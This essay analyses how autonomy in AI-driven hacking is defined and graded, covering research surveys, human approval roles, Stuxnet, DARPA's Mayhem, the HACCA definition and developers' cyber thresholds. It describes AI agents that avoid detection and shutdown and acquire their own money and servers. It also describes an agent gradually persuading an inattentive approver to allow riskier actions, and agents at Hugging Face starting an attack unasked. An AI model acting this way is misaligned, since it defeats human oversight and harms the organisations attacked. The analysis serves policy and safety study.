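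These scales are useful because they show which test results support which claims. Kouremetis and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90% of the questions correctly in a multiple-choice test of offensive knowledge. That is evidence about its use as an assistant, but only weak evidence about whether it could run an operation. To test the ability to run operations, they had models act as attackers in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of networks under attack, where Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral models did markedly better than earlier ones. The results date from February 2025 and are too old to indicate what current models can do, but the distinction between the two kinds of evidence still applies.

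A less autonomous use of AI is not always less dangerous. SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats* quotes the MITRE team as writing that offensive operations have historically needed highly educated operators, teams from several disciplines and a wealthy sponsor. A good AI assistant could give operators some of the expertise they lack without interacting with a target itself.

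### Where published systems fall

Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and graded the offensive and defensive systems described in them on a four-level scale. Like Feng and colleagues, they grade the authority that designers give a system. They point out that an assistant at Level 1 and an agent at Level 3 may run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves each action.

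| Level | What the system does | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes recommendations and takes no action by itself | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | Assists a human operator as a "copilot" | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | Carries out parts of the work, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Plans and carries out the whole task with minimal or no human intervention | 39 | 5 |
| Total | | 47 | 35 |

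Level 3, the top of this scale, contains 83% of the offensive systems (39 of 47) but only 14% of the defensive ones, most of which are at Levels 1 and 2. On Mayoral-Vilches's older scale, Level 3 is two steps below the top and still requires a person for unexpected cases. VulnBot is at Level 3 on both scales. Someone who knew only the older scale could take the 83% figure to mean that most offensive agents still need regular help.

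The top level, "minimal or no" intervention, also covers a wide range, from agents that need an occasional hint to agents that need no help.

Level 3 systems work unassisted on whatever task their designers chose, which might be a single puzzle or a single web application. They need not carry out a complete intrusion, although the definition uses the phrase "end-to-end". Shahriar and colleagues also recorded which stages of an attack each paper covers. Discovering vulnerabilities is covered in 52 papers and exploiting them in 50, but only 13 cover what follows a successful break-in and three cover taking data out. At least 36 of the 39 systems at Level 3 therefore appear to stop short of taking data.

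The gap between offence and defence in these papers mostly reflects what the designers wanted. Shahriar and colleagues explain that researchers build offensive agents to complete tasks unaided, often inside sealed test environments. A defensive agent that wrongly disconnects a machine can disrupt a working business, so its designers keep a person in charge. The numbers are therefore poor evidence that AI is better at attacking than at defending. They also cover published research systems, and real attackers may make different choices.

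The survey also reports that 17.0% of the offensive systems keep an approval step, against 85.7% of the defensive ones. These percentages add no independent support, because Shahriar and colleagues count every system below Level 3 as having an approval step, so the figures follow directly from the table. At least one placement also looks doubtful. Their example of a rare defensive system at Level 3 is "LLM-Assisted CTI" (cyber threat intelligence), from a paper they describe elsewhere as a study of failures in assisted workflows.

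### An approver who accepts everything

Any scale that grades the human's role has trouble with nominal approval, in which a person has the power to refuse but never really uses it. The freight tester's assigned role was to approve requests, and she approved forty without reading them. That role puts her agent at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale and Level 2 on the survey's. If the grade depended on what she contributed, the agent would be at the top of both scales.

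Feng and colleagues call this "rubber stamping" and list it as an open problem for Level 4. They worry that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to allow riskier actions. The agent would then gain autonomy during the operation while its official level stayed the same.

The piece in The Cipher Brief argues that if reviewers check or redo all of the AI's work, they lose much of the benefit of using it, but if they don't, there is little point in having them. It concedes that some reviewers catch errors, including obvious ones that AI systems are bad at recognising, and that their corrections can help train the model.

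The dilemma is slightly overstated for hacking, because a quick approval can matter a great deal if the approver checks the right thing. A tester can notice that the next machine belongs to a different company without repeating the agent's search for flaws. That check might take five seconds and prevent the most serious mistake of the test.

It is hard to tell from a log whether an operator read the requests she approved. Forty approvals without a refusal could mean that she read nothing, or that she read everything and the agent made forty sensible proposals. Timing helps somewhat, since nobody reads forty technical requests in two minutes, but a long pause may only mean that she was away from her desk. The organisers of a test could insert a request that she ought to refuse, such as one involving a machine outside the agreed limits, but investigators of a real intrusion can't do that.

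The freight company can fairly hold the tester responsible for the night's work under the role she accepted, because she could have stopped the agent at any point. But an AI developer assessing what the agent can do should treat the run as nearly unassisted, because she only clicked to give permission.

### A reviewer who can veto only afterwards

Suppose instead that the agent works through the night without asking for anything, and the tester reviews its findings in the morning before they go to the freight company. By then the break-in has already happened, and she can only decide which findings to pass on.

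Mayoral-Vilches would count her as in the loop, as he did XBOW's reviewers, even though her review comes afterward. He also uses the term more broadly than most writers, to include the user who writes the prompts, guides the tool and judges its findings. Applied strictly, that usage would leave very few operations without a human in the loop, since someone gives every agent a goal and someone usually looks at the results.

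The usual definition of "in the loop", in which the system waits for a human before it acts, is more useful when the grader applies it to one action at a time. The tester was out of the loop for the intrusion, because the agent entered the records server without waiting for her, but she was in the loop for the report, because the agent waited for her before it went out. The same analysis fits XBOW's reviewers and explains how the company and Mayoral-Vilches could disagree about the same review.

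The case doesn't fit a single level on the other two scales either. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the tester was at most an observer for the break-in but an approver for the report. On the survey's scale, the agent is at Level 2 if sending the report is a "critical decision point" and at Level 3 if it isn't, but the definition doesn't specify which decisions are critical. In an intrusion, irreversible actions seem the natural candidates. A late veto does little to stop a data theft, because the data has already left the network. It would be more effective if the agent copied the files to a holding area inside the network and waited for a decision before sending them out.

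### A worm that follows fixed rules

A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, can operate without any human involvement after its release. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010 and which the United States and Israel reportedly built, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It could receive instructions over the internet, but the plant's computers were not connected, so its makers wrote everything it needed into its code in advance. It spread, recognised its target equipment and sabotaged it without further instructions.

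Experts disagree about how autonomous Stuxnet was. Wettstein examined Stuxnet and Conficker, a worm that spread through Windows computers from 2008, and concluded that cyber operations show low to medium levels of autonomy. The Australian Army Research Centre uses Stuxnet as its example of an autonomous capability in an offensive operation. In *Should the U.S. use autonomous cyber weapons?*, Healey says it was apparently the first autonomous weapon, with "an algorithm, not a human hand, pulling the trigger".

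Most of the disagreement is about what "autonomy" means. The Australian Army Research Centre defines it as the ability to pursue a goal in some environment without direct or real-time human control, and explicitly includes systems that only follow predetermined instructions. Stuxnet meets that definition, but so do many ordinary firewalls, as the centre acknowledges. A low or medium rating makes more sense if autonomy requires a system to work out its own steps, because Stuxnet's makers had already chosen the target and the method.

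Feng and colleagues' definition covers only how far the designers meant a system to run without its user, which would put Stuxnet at Level 5. Their description of Level 5, however, has the agent make its own plans and change them when it meets an obstacle. The survey's Level 3 likewise requires planning and reasoning. The label "out of the loop" fits Stuxnet and Mayhem equally well, even though Mayhem chose its own opponents and methods during the contest. A scale of human roles can establish that no person was directing the system, but a grader needs a separate measure of how much the system adapted to tell whether it was directing itself or only following a fixed course.

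The Australian Army Research Centre doubts that such categories help much. A system can be autonomous in some functions and not in others, and the balance can shift during an operation, so sorting systems into "automated", "semi-autonomous" and "fully autonomous" is often simplistic. The Centre prefers to ask whether a system performs a significant function with a significant degree of autonomy. That is a sensible legal test, but deciding what counts as "significant" takes as much judgement as applying any of the levels.

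### Human control that varies with context

The Australian Army Research Centre also argues that an autonomous system can still be under human control. People control a system like Stuxnet in advance by setting its goal, its instructions and the conditions under which it acts. A scale based only on live approvals would leave out this control, even though Stuxnet's makers controlled what it attacked more tightly than someone who approves an agent's requests with little scrutiny.

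Legal writers on military cyber operations have therefore argued, on both humanitarian and military grounds, that the degree of human control should depend on the context. A program that looks for one distinctive type of machine inside an isolated plant may need little live supervision, because its makers can check beforehand what it will attack. A program running uncontained on the internet will encounter systems that civilians and armed forces share, and may not be able to judge whether attacking them would be lawful. These writers argue that commanders should keep some live control over such a program or perhaps not use it at all. They also argue that people should decide how much force to use and whether to respond to an attack in self-defence.

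These writers recognise that a human presence is not enough. People tend to trust a computer's output over their own judgement, a habit called automation bias, and more so when they don't understand how the system works. The writers want operators to have proper training and systems they can understand, which is also the most obvious remedy for nominal approval.

A context-based rule can require less human control over an attack than over a defence. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, the effects of an offensive operation are generally foreseeable, so its planners can design the system to stay within the law. A "hack-back", a counterattack that a defensive system launches by itself, is more difficult because the system would have to make complex legal and factual assessments on the spot. If it got them wrong, it could escalate a conflict.

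The argument for lighter control over offence depends on how much the planners know in advance. Most of the cyber capabilities that the Australian Army Research Centre considered required prior knowledge of the target network, but it expected later ones to receive only a goal and develop their own strategy. Language-model agents can already do this. Their users are less able to predict what the agents will do, which strengthens the case for keeping a person involved in important decisions.

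## What counts as full autonomy

An agent that receives only a goal and works out the rest would be near the top of most of these scales, but writers disagree about what the top level should require. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives one of the most demanding definitions. It describes a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) as an AI system that conducts multi-stage hacking campaigns without meaningful human direction, at a level comparable to today's top criminal groups or state-affiliated hackers.

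### What a HACCA has to do

In a multi-stage campaign, the agent moves through several machines on a well-defended network over weeks or longer. Ee and colleagues call this "end-to-end" autonomy, a phrase AI developers also use in their cyber thresholds. A system that only finds software flaws wouldn't qualify, however well it did so.

The requirement about human direction is less clear because its wording varies. The report's summary rules out "continuous human oversight", its definition rules out "human supervision", and its forecast assumes no human input at all. A campaign whose operator checks it every Friday and sometimes changes its priorities would meet the requirement as worded in the summary, but not as worded in the definition.

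The skill requirement is the most precise. Ee and colleagues base it on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation, that divides offensive operations into five categories by the resources behind them. OC1 is an operation by an amateur with up to $1,000 and several days, and OC5 is a leading state's top-priority operation, with up to 1,000 people and $1 billion. A HACCA must reach at least OC3, which Ee and colleagues equate with ten experienced hackers working for several months on a budget of up to $1 million. They chose this level because it marks the shift from opportunistic attacks to campaigns with strategic effects, such as the 2021 attack on the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline.

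Even this requirement has two versions. *When AI Runs the Operations*, Just Security's summary of the research, sets the minimum at "tens" of hackers and a million dollars, which is the most that an OC3 group would spend. The full report is also inconsistent about lasting access to a network. Its definition requires this of every HACCA, but an appendix lists it as an ability of groups at OC4 and above.

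A HACCA also needs to keep itself running, which Ee and colleagues divide into five functions:

- setting up and maintaining the computers it runs on
- coordinating its copies
- obtaining computing power and money
- avoiding detection and shutdown
- adapting and improving itself

An agent without human support needs all five. When people direct the campaign, they can take over some of the five, for instance by preparing the computers before launch. A system can therefore qualify because of what it could do alone, even if its operators do part of the work.

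Ee and colleagues don't define numbered levels below a HACCA. They mention "early HACCA-like systems" and describe one partial version, which completes attacks on its own but relies on people to obtain infrastructure, escape shutdown or improve it. RAND's OC4 and OC5 could serve as higher grades, but they measure skill and resources, so they wouldn't help grade a system that still needs some direction.

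### When one might arrive

Ee and colleagues estimate the arrival date from the length of tasks AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, that length was 6 hours 34 minutes on software tasks. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach a working month, or about 192 hours, in late 2028. The UK AI Security Institute's figures for cyber tasks (1 hour 20 minutes, doubling every eight months) give a date in the second quarter of 2030. Ee and colleagues present these dates as rough estimates that assume past trends continue.

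The target of a working month at 50% success is lower than the definition implies. Some steps in an intrusion allow only one attempt, and at 80% success, GPT-5.2's task length falls to 55 minutes. A campaign by ten people over several months also takes much more work than one person does in a month. If "several" means three, it takes thirty times as much work, which would move the two dates to about 2031 and 2033. That probably overstates the delay, because an agent could divide the work among its copies.

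METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that faster rate, software agents would reach the one-month mark in early 2027. Forecasters using the same definition can therefore arrive at dates at least six years apart, depending on how they quantify it.

### Independence and skill

The HACCA definition combines two quantities that Feng and colleagues keep separate: independence (how far the agent proceeds without people) and skill (how difficult a task it can complete). Ee and colleagues blur the two when they measure an agent's "degree of autonomy" by the length of the tasks it can handle. If two agents attack the same network overnight without help and only one breaks in, they were equally independent, but the one that broke in was more skilled.

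A system needs little or no skill to meet many definitions of autonomy. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports that the most commonly cited definition for weapons comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, under which a system is autonomous if it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that chose targets badly and usually missed them would still meet this definition.

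Definitions of autonomy in cyber operations vary. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes agents that plan and carry out operations for a state. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) covers systems that choose targets and actions without real-time human approval. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines an "autonomous cyber attack" much more narrowly, as the steps from analysing a vulnerability to producing a working exploit.

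| Term | What people may still supply | Skill required |
|---|---|---|
| HACCA | A goal and perhaps occasional oversight | Equal to ten experienced hackers over several months |
| Military AI cyber agent | A general goal | Enough to plan and carry out an operation, with no stated standard |
| Autonomous cyber weapon | A state's authorisation and a set of possible targets | None stated |
| Autonomous cyber attack | Everything before the analysis and after the exploit | Enough to produce a working exploit |

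A system can meet the last definition before it has broken into anything. Software makers also use the word "autonomous" loosely. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examines twelve popular open-source hacking tools, all designed to be "fully autonomous". That label describes how the tools are meant to run and doesn't indicate how well they hack.

Separating the two quantities gives four combinations:

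| | Low skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|
| **People direct it** | A chat adviser that suggests common weaknesses to the freight tester | The agents in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign |
| **It works alone** | A test agent that solves easy puzzles but can't recover from an error | A HACCA |

The GTG-1002 attackers used Anthropic's model to automate 80–90% of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says humans were involved only at critical decision points, but that involvement still keeps the campaign out of the bottom row. The unskilled agent that works alone is based on puzzle tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, where agents often succeeded on the first try or not at all.

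An agent's autonomy depends partly on its capability, because working alone for a long time takes particular skills. Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels* distinguishes narrow technical skills, such as finding a flaw in a program, from the broad agentic skills needed to pursue a goal through many steps in a messy environment. Removing every approval step from a weak agent won't enable it to run a month-long campaign.

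### Other conditions for the top level

Definitions of full autonomy also differ on whether the agent must choose its own target. An autonomous cyber weapon chooses its target from a set, within limits a state has authorised. Dubber and Lazar's agent might receive the instruction "disrupt elections in country X" and have to identify the relevant organisations itself. A HACCA must be able to "initiate" operations, but Ee and colleagues don't specify whether that includes choosing the victim. SAE's rule that a person may set the destination is a weak precedent, because choosing whom to attack matters far more than choosing where to drive.

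A general goal requires more of an agent than a specific one, even when someone has already chosen the target. If the goal is "copy the customer file from this server", the freight tester's agent has to find a route, but if it is "find out what this company's rivals would most like to know", the agent also has to decide what is worth taking. In 2025, Dubber and Lazar considered this kind of decision the part of an attack that AI handled least well. They argued that specialised AI tools could already complete every earlier stage with little or no help, and that the main remaining problem was combining those tools into one reliable system.

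Only the HACCA definition, of the four, includes obtaining computing power and money. This has little to do with how much help an agent needs with the hacking itself, since a state or criminal group can pay for the servers.

None of the four definitions lists recovery from errors as a separate condition, but an agent can't finish a long operation alone without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents that issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and needed human help to recover from simple mistakes. According to the report, there were no known reports as of February 2026 of a general-purpose AI system carrying out an end-to-end attack in the real world, but this predates the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

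Active defenders make recovery harder because they can close a route while the agent is using it. The HACCA definition accounts for them by requiring success against well-defended networks and the ability to avoid detection.

### Full independence in a closed contest

An agent can be fully independent and still meet only some of these conditions, as in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, which Mayhem won. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the agency modelled the contest on capture-the-flag tournaments for human experts, and seven systems competed for nearly $4 million. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Supercomputers Seek and Destroy Software Bugs in DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge* reports that expert teams programmed the machines beforehand and that the contest lasted eight hours.

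Mayhem would be at the top autonomy level on any scale based on live human involvement. It also faced active defenders, which are missing from many of the simulated networks used to test AI agents today. But DARPA chose the six opponents, wrote the rules and defined success. Mayhem didn't have to find a victim, pay for its computer or interpret a vague instruction. Dubber and Lazar describe such contests as "narrowly constrained and legible" and doubt that success in them reflects the messiness of real networks.

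Mayhem then became the first machine invited to the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacker conference (DARPA, 2016). The organisers adopted the Challenge's format so that Mayhem could take part. It was ahead of some human teams at times but finished last of fifteen, with 72,047 points against 113,555 for the winners. Shellphish, whose machine had come third in the Challenge, finished tenth as a human team.

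Mayhem worked alone in both contests. It finished first among seven machines and then last among fifteen teams, so whether its skill puts it in the same cell of the grid as a HACCA depends on which opponents the grader compares it with.

### How high to set the bar

The best argument for a demanding definition is that it reserves the term for systems that create a new kind of danger. Ee and colleagues focus on end-to-end autonomy because a system with it could become an attacker in its own right if its operators lost control. An agent that depends on its operators for servers would probably stop when they stopped paying, while one that could get its own money and servers might continue. The requirement to obtain computing power and money makes sense for this purpose, even though it seems out of place in a measure of hacking.

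A high bar also makes strict rules more practical. Ee and colleagues want senior executives or ministers to authorise high-risk offensive operations that use HACCA-level agents. If the term covered any tool whose maker calls it fully autonomous, such a rule could apply to routine security tests.

The argument against a high bar is that serious harm doesn't require full autonomy. The Morris worm of 1988 was simple code, yet it infected about a tenth of the computers then on the internet. Legis1 reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, has warned that less sophisticated criminal groups could now conduct large-scale attacks using agents that work with limited human supervision.

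The HACCA report itself contains some of the best evidence for this objection. On average, human attackers steal data about three days after first getting in and launch ransomware after about four. Agents that can work alone for a few days might therefore do ordinary criminal damage long before any agent can manage a month-long campaign. They wouldn't need to be reliable either, because an attacker who can easily retry needs only an occasional success. Ee and colleagues accept that less capable systems can also change the threat.

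Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows that a system can have advanced capabilities without meeting the full definition. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The HACCA report associates that ability with groups at OC4 and above, but finding flaws is only one part of a campaign. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, IAPS, which also published the HACCA report, expects the automated attacks now emerging to be "highly opportunistic" and to exploit years of neglected security. Such attacks do not meet its HACCA threshold.

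An attacker can make up for whatever an agent lacks. If an agent can break into a freight company but can't rent a server, a criminal can rent one for it in a few minutes. The agent would not qualify as a HACCA, but the company would lose the same records as it would in a fully autonomous attack.

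## How developers' cyber thresholds describe autonomy

If an AI developer waited to add safeguards until its model could attack entirely by itself, the safeguards would come too late to prevent attacks that people carry out with the model's help. Besides autonomy, most developers' thresholds refer to how much a model helps people or how much damage could follow. Automation wording describes what the model does without people, in phrases such as "end-to-end" and "without human intervention". Uplift wording compares what an attacker can do with and without the model. Damage wording describes the result in terms of deaths or money, or with an adjective such as "severe".

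The same model can cross a threshold under one of these wordings but not another. Suppose a model can guide a beginner through the whole break-in at the freight company but goes wrong within minutes if nobody corrects it. It falls short of a threshold worded in terms of automation but probably crosses one worded in terms of uplift. Whether it crosses one worded in terms of damage depends on how many beginners attempt such a break-in and what the stolen records are worth, and testing the model can't determine either.

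Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. High requires safeguards before a model is released, and Critical requires them during development too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, restates these levels as Tiers 2 and 3. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber level, although the first version (2024) had a second, named after autonomy. The table also paraphrases the 2025 frameworks of Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

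| Developer and level | Wording | Kind | Assumed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of flaws | Uplift and automation | "Reasonably hardened targets" for whole operations, none stated for flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Zero-day exploits "without human intervention", or novel attacks "given only a high level desired goal" | Automation | "Many hardened real-world critical systems", or "hardened targets" |
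| OpenAI, Tier 2 (2026) | "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", by the same means as High | Uplift and automation | As for High |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber autonomy level 1 (2024, since dropped) | Full automation of opportunistic attacks | Automation | Organisations with limited security |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 (2026) | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift and damage | None stated |
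| Meta, High and Critical (2025) | Uplift towards, or unique enablement of, scenarios such as an automated break-in | Uplift and automation | A company network with good security |
| Anthropic, no formal level (2025) | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Uplift and automation | None stated |
| Microsoft, upper levels (2025) | Meaningful uplift to less skilled attackers for highly disruptive attacks | Uplift and damage | Includes critical infrastructure |
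| Amazon (2025) | Material uplift that lets a moderately skilled attacker find new flaws and automate their exploitation | Uplift and automation | None stated |

A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

### What High requires

The main condition in OpenAI's definition of High is that the model removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale. OpenAI gives two ways a model can do this. One is automating a whole operation, from start to finish, against a target that is "reasonably hardened". The other is automating the work of finding and exploiting flaws that are "operationally relevant".

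Automating discovery and exploitation covers much less of an attack. An agent could meet this criterion after two of the four phases, by finding a flaw in the freight company's login page and using it to get in, even if it then couldn't find its way around the network. A model can therefore reach High without being able to complete the attack on the freight company.

Whether assistance alone can reach High depends mostly on the words "including by", which ordinarily introduce examples rather than a complete list. Suppose a criminal group has three people skilled enough to break into a company, and a chat model lets thirty of its less skilled members do the same work while typing every command themselves. The model has automated nothing, but it has removed the bottleneck, which was the shortage of skilled people, so it meets the main condition for High. It would fall short of High if the two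 examples were read as a complete list, because both begin with "automating".

Other parts of the framework support the broader reading. OpenAI describes its thresholds as covering things an AI system might help someone do or might do by itself. It also lists "Long-range Autonomy" as a separate research area, defined as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack "without being directed by a human". OpenAI would hardly need this separate category if every model at High already had that ability. The framework even allows OpenAI to argue that a model at High is safe from acting on its own account because it can't work autonomously.

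In its 2026 description of Tier 2, OpenAI puts uplift first ("substantial capability uplift to small organizations") and treats automation as one means of providing it. But Tier 1, the lowest, already includes "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" that use known methods. Ordinary help with a real attack therefore isn't enough for Tier 2, however useful the attacker finds it.

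High is best read as including assistance, but only if it changes how many attacks people can carry out. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, instead thinks High requires automation and worries that AI could "massively boost humans" before it automates anything. In the press, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) also emphasised independence, reporting that OpenAI had seen capabilities rise particularly because its models could work by themselves for longer.

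OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 make the tier harder to apply because they set a higher bar than its description. The examples describe a model that can scale up existing attacks, show technical novelty, run long stealthy campaigns or short aggressive ones, and do so consistently. A model that only automated the exploitation of familiar flaws would match the description but miss most of the examples.

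The word "existing" is also a problem because the definition gives no baseline date. If last year's model already removed a bottleneck, this year's model can't remove it, so a literal reader could conclude that the newer, better model is below High. OpenAI surely doesn't intend this. For biological weapons, it avoids the problem by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021.

### How High changed

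OpenAI's High threshold used to require more independence. In the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model reached High by doing either of two things without human intervention: developing high-value exploits against hardened targets, or carrying out whole operations when given a detailed strategy. In the 2025 version, OpenAI removed the phrase about human intervention from High, left it in Critical, and softened "hardened" to "reasonably hardened". An operation like GTG-1002, in which people still made a few important decisions, would have been hard to fit into the 2023 wording but fits the current wording much more easily.

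The 2023 version also had a Medium level for models that made human operators more productive at key tasks, for instance by saving them more than half their time. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels in 2025, saying they played no part in how it ran its preparedness work.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, accepts that the two lower levels may have had no function but regrets their removal, because they gave outsiders a scale for rating each model and discussing how fast models were approaching danger. Their removal is also a loss for readers interested in autonomy, who could tell from a model's level between 2023 and 2025 whether OpenAI thought it was speeding up hackers or replacing them. Tier 1 restores something like a lower level, but it groups models that repeat public information with models that give material help to an attack in progress.

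The definition of severe harm has also changed. In the Preparedness Framework, it means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. In the newer document, it includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The financial thresholds differ by a factor of more than a hundred, although OpenAI describes the model's abilities in almost the same way in both documents. OpenAI (2026) explains that the two documents serve different purposes and calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. A reader may still assume that a model at High threatens hundreds of billions of dollars in losses when the tier in question requires a much smaller loss.

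### What Critical requires

OpenAI separates its High and Critical levels mainly by how new the threat is, rather than by how much human involvement remains. High capabilities significantly increase existing risks, while Critical capabilities bring a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

A model can meet the level in either of two ways. The first is to find flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working zero-day exploits of every severity, using tools but without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out novel attack strategies end-to-end against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

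A model meets the exploit condition once its exploits work. It doesn't have to choose a victim, move through a network or take anything. A model could produce a hundred dangerous exploits overnight, reach Critical, OpenAI's highest level, and still be unable to find the freight company's customer records. An attacker could easily use those exploits, so OpenAI has good reason to treat such a model as dangerous. But a Critical rating reached this way measures ability at one very difficult kind of work, not independence across an operation.

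The attack condition is closer to what most people mean by an autonomous attacker. Each part of it narrows the field:

- "Devise and execute" excludes a model that only plans, and also one that only follows a plan.
- "Novel strategies" excludes a model that works through a familiar routine, however well it does so. If an agent robbed the freight company by trying known flaws until one worked, it would have needed no help and would arguably still miss the condition.
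- "Given only a high level desired goal" limits what people may supply.

The 2023 text helps clarify the last phrase. Its High threshold allowed a person to provide a detailed strategy, while Critical already had its present wording, so "only" most likely means "without a strategy". People still choose the goal, but goals vary in how much they specify. "Copy the customer records of this freight company" and "make money" are both arguably high-level goals, yet the second leaves far more decisions to the model, including whom to attack and what to steal. The phrase also doesn't specify whether people may supply passwords, a list of addresses, or the servers from which the model operates.

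It also describes what the model receives at the start, but not what happens afterwards. The freight tester could enter a goal at six in the evening and then approve forty requests during the night. The exploit condition includes the words "without human intervention" but the attack condition doesn't, so a strict reader could argue that the attack condition allows her approvals. The examples for Tier 3, which has a nearly identical definition, are evidence against this reading because they include "self-directed campaign orchestration" and "sustained end-to-end operations without human intervention".

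Neither condition covers buying servers or evading shutdown. OpenAI places the ability to survive, replicate and acquire resources in another research category, "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation". Its Critical level therefore covers a narrower range of abilities than Ee and colleagues' HACCA definition, which also requires the abilities in that category.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model GPT-6 Astra had met Critical and explained the level to the public in simpler words. It said that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". This is looser than the definition, because someone who steps in at every tenth step has intervened without guiding each one. The explanation also paraphrases only the exploit condition, so it doesn't claim that the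 model can run whole attacks by itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) used the same phrase two days later, when the model came out.

### The rewriting since August 2026

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used a milder word, committing the company to "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and release and to reflect what future models can do. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons.

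The definition of Critical has not changed so far. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated it on 7 August, before the announcement, and the September post on Astra gave the same two conditions in the April 2025 wording. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported that OpenAI rated a new model Critical and its predecessor High in November, so both labels were still in use.

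OpenAI has changed how it treats models while it trains and tests them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate stages for research, internal use and release, with a safety review before a model can advance. The change responds to a kind of autonomy that the two cyber levels handle badly. At Hugging Face, no malicious user had asked the agents to attack. The levels' definitions describe what a model can do when someone wants an attack. They don't cover a model's tendency to start one unasked, which the September post treats as a separate route to harm.

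### What Google did with its autonomy level

Google DeepMind once had the clearest autonomy threshold of any developer. In the May 2024 version, "Cyber autonomy level 1" applied to a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. An opportunistic attacker picks the easiest victim rather than pursuing a particular one.

Google's level required complete independence but only modest skill. OpenAI's High threshold allows some human involvement but assumes better-defended targets. An agent that found and broke into badly maintained websites without supervision would have reached Google's level but might well have fallen short of OpenAI's.

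Google also had a level for "enablement", which a model reached if it made an amateur capable of sophisticated and severe attacks. Because automation and uplift had separate levels, a model could reach one without the other, and readers would know which it had reached. No other threshold in the table separates the two as clearly.

Google DeepMind (2025) kept the autonomy level in version 2.0, published that February, and turned enablement into "Cyber uplift level 1". A model now reached this level if it gave significant help with high-impact attacks and cut their overall cost or resources by a factor of ten or more, which testers could at least try to measure. If the freight job normally took forty hours of expert work, a model would have to cut that to four, or save money on a similar scale.

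Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, dropped the autonomy level and the factor of ten. It kept only the uplift level, which it redefined as "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Version 3.1, from April 2026, has the same level. The only cyber change it lists is a higher recommended standard of protection for the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of the model.

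Google DeepMind (2025) gave a general reason for the change when it announced version 3.0, saying it had "sharpened" its definitions to single out the critical threats that need the strictest governance. For the autonomy level, this presumably means that easy attacks on badly protected organisations aren't severe enough to count, even when a machine carries them out unaided.

That is reasonable for one attack but less convincing for a hundred thousand. Full automation matters largely because attacks can be repeated with little extra effort, and many organisations are badly protected. Google's new definition could still cover this case, since expected harm depends on both how often attacks succeed and how much damage each one does. But it is unclear whether, under the definition, many small losses can add up to severe harm or a single incident has to be severe.

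Version 3.1 also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. The old level would fit naturally in this category, but Google hasn't set a tracked level for cyber. It has set them for weapons such as biological ones and for models that might escape human control, and it may add others later.

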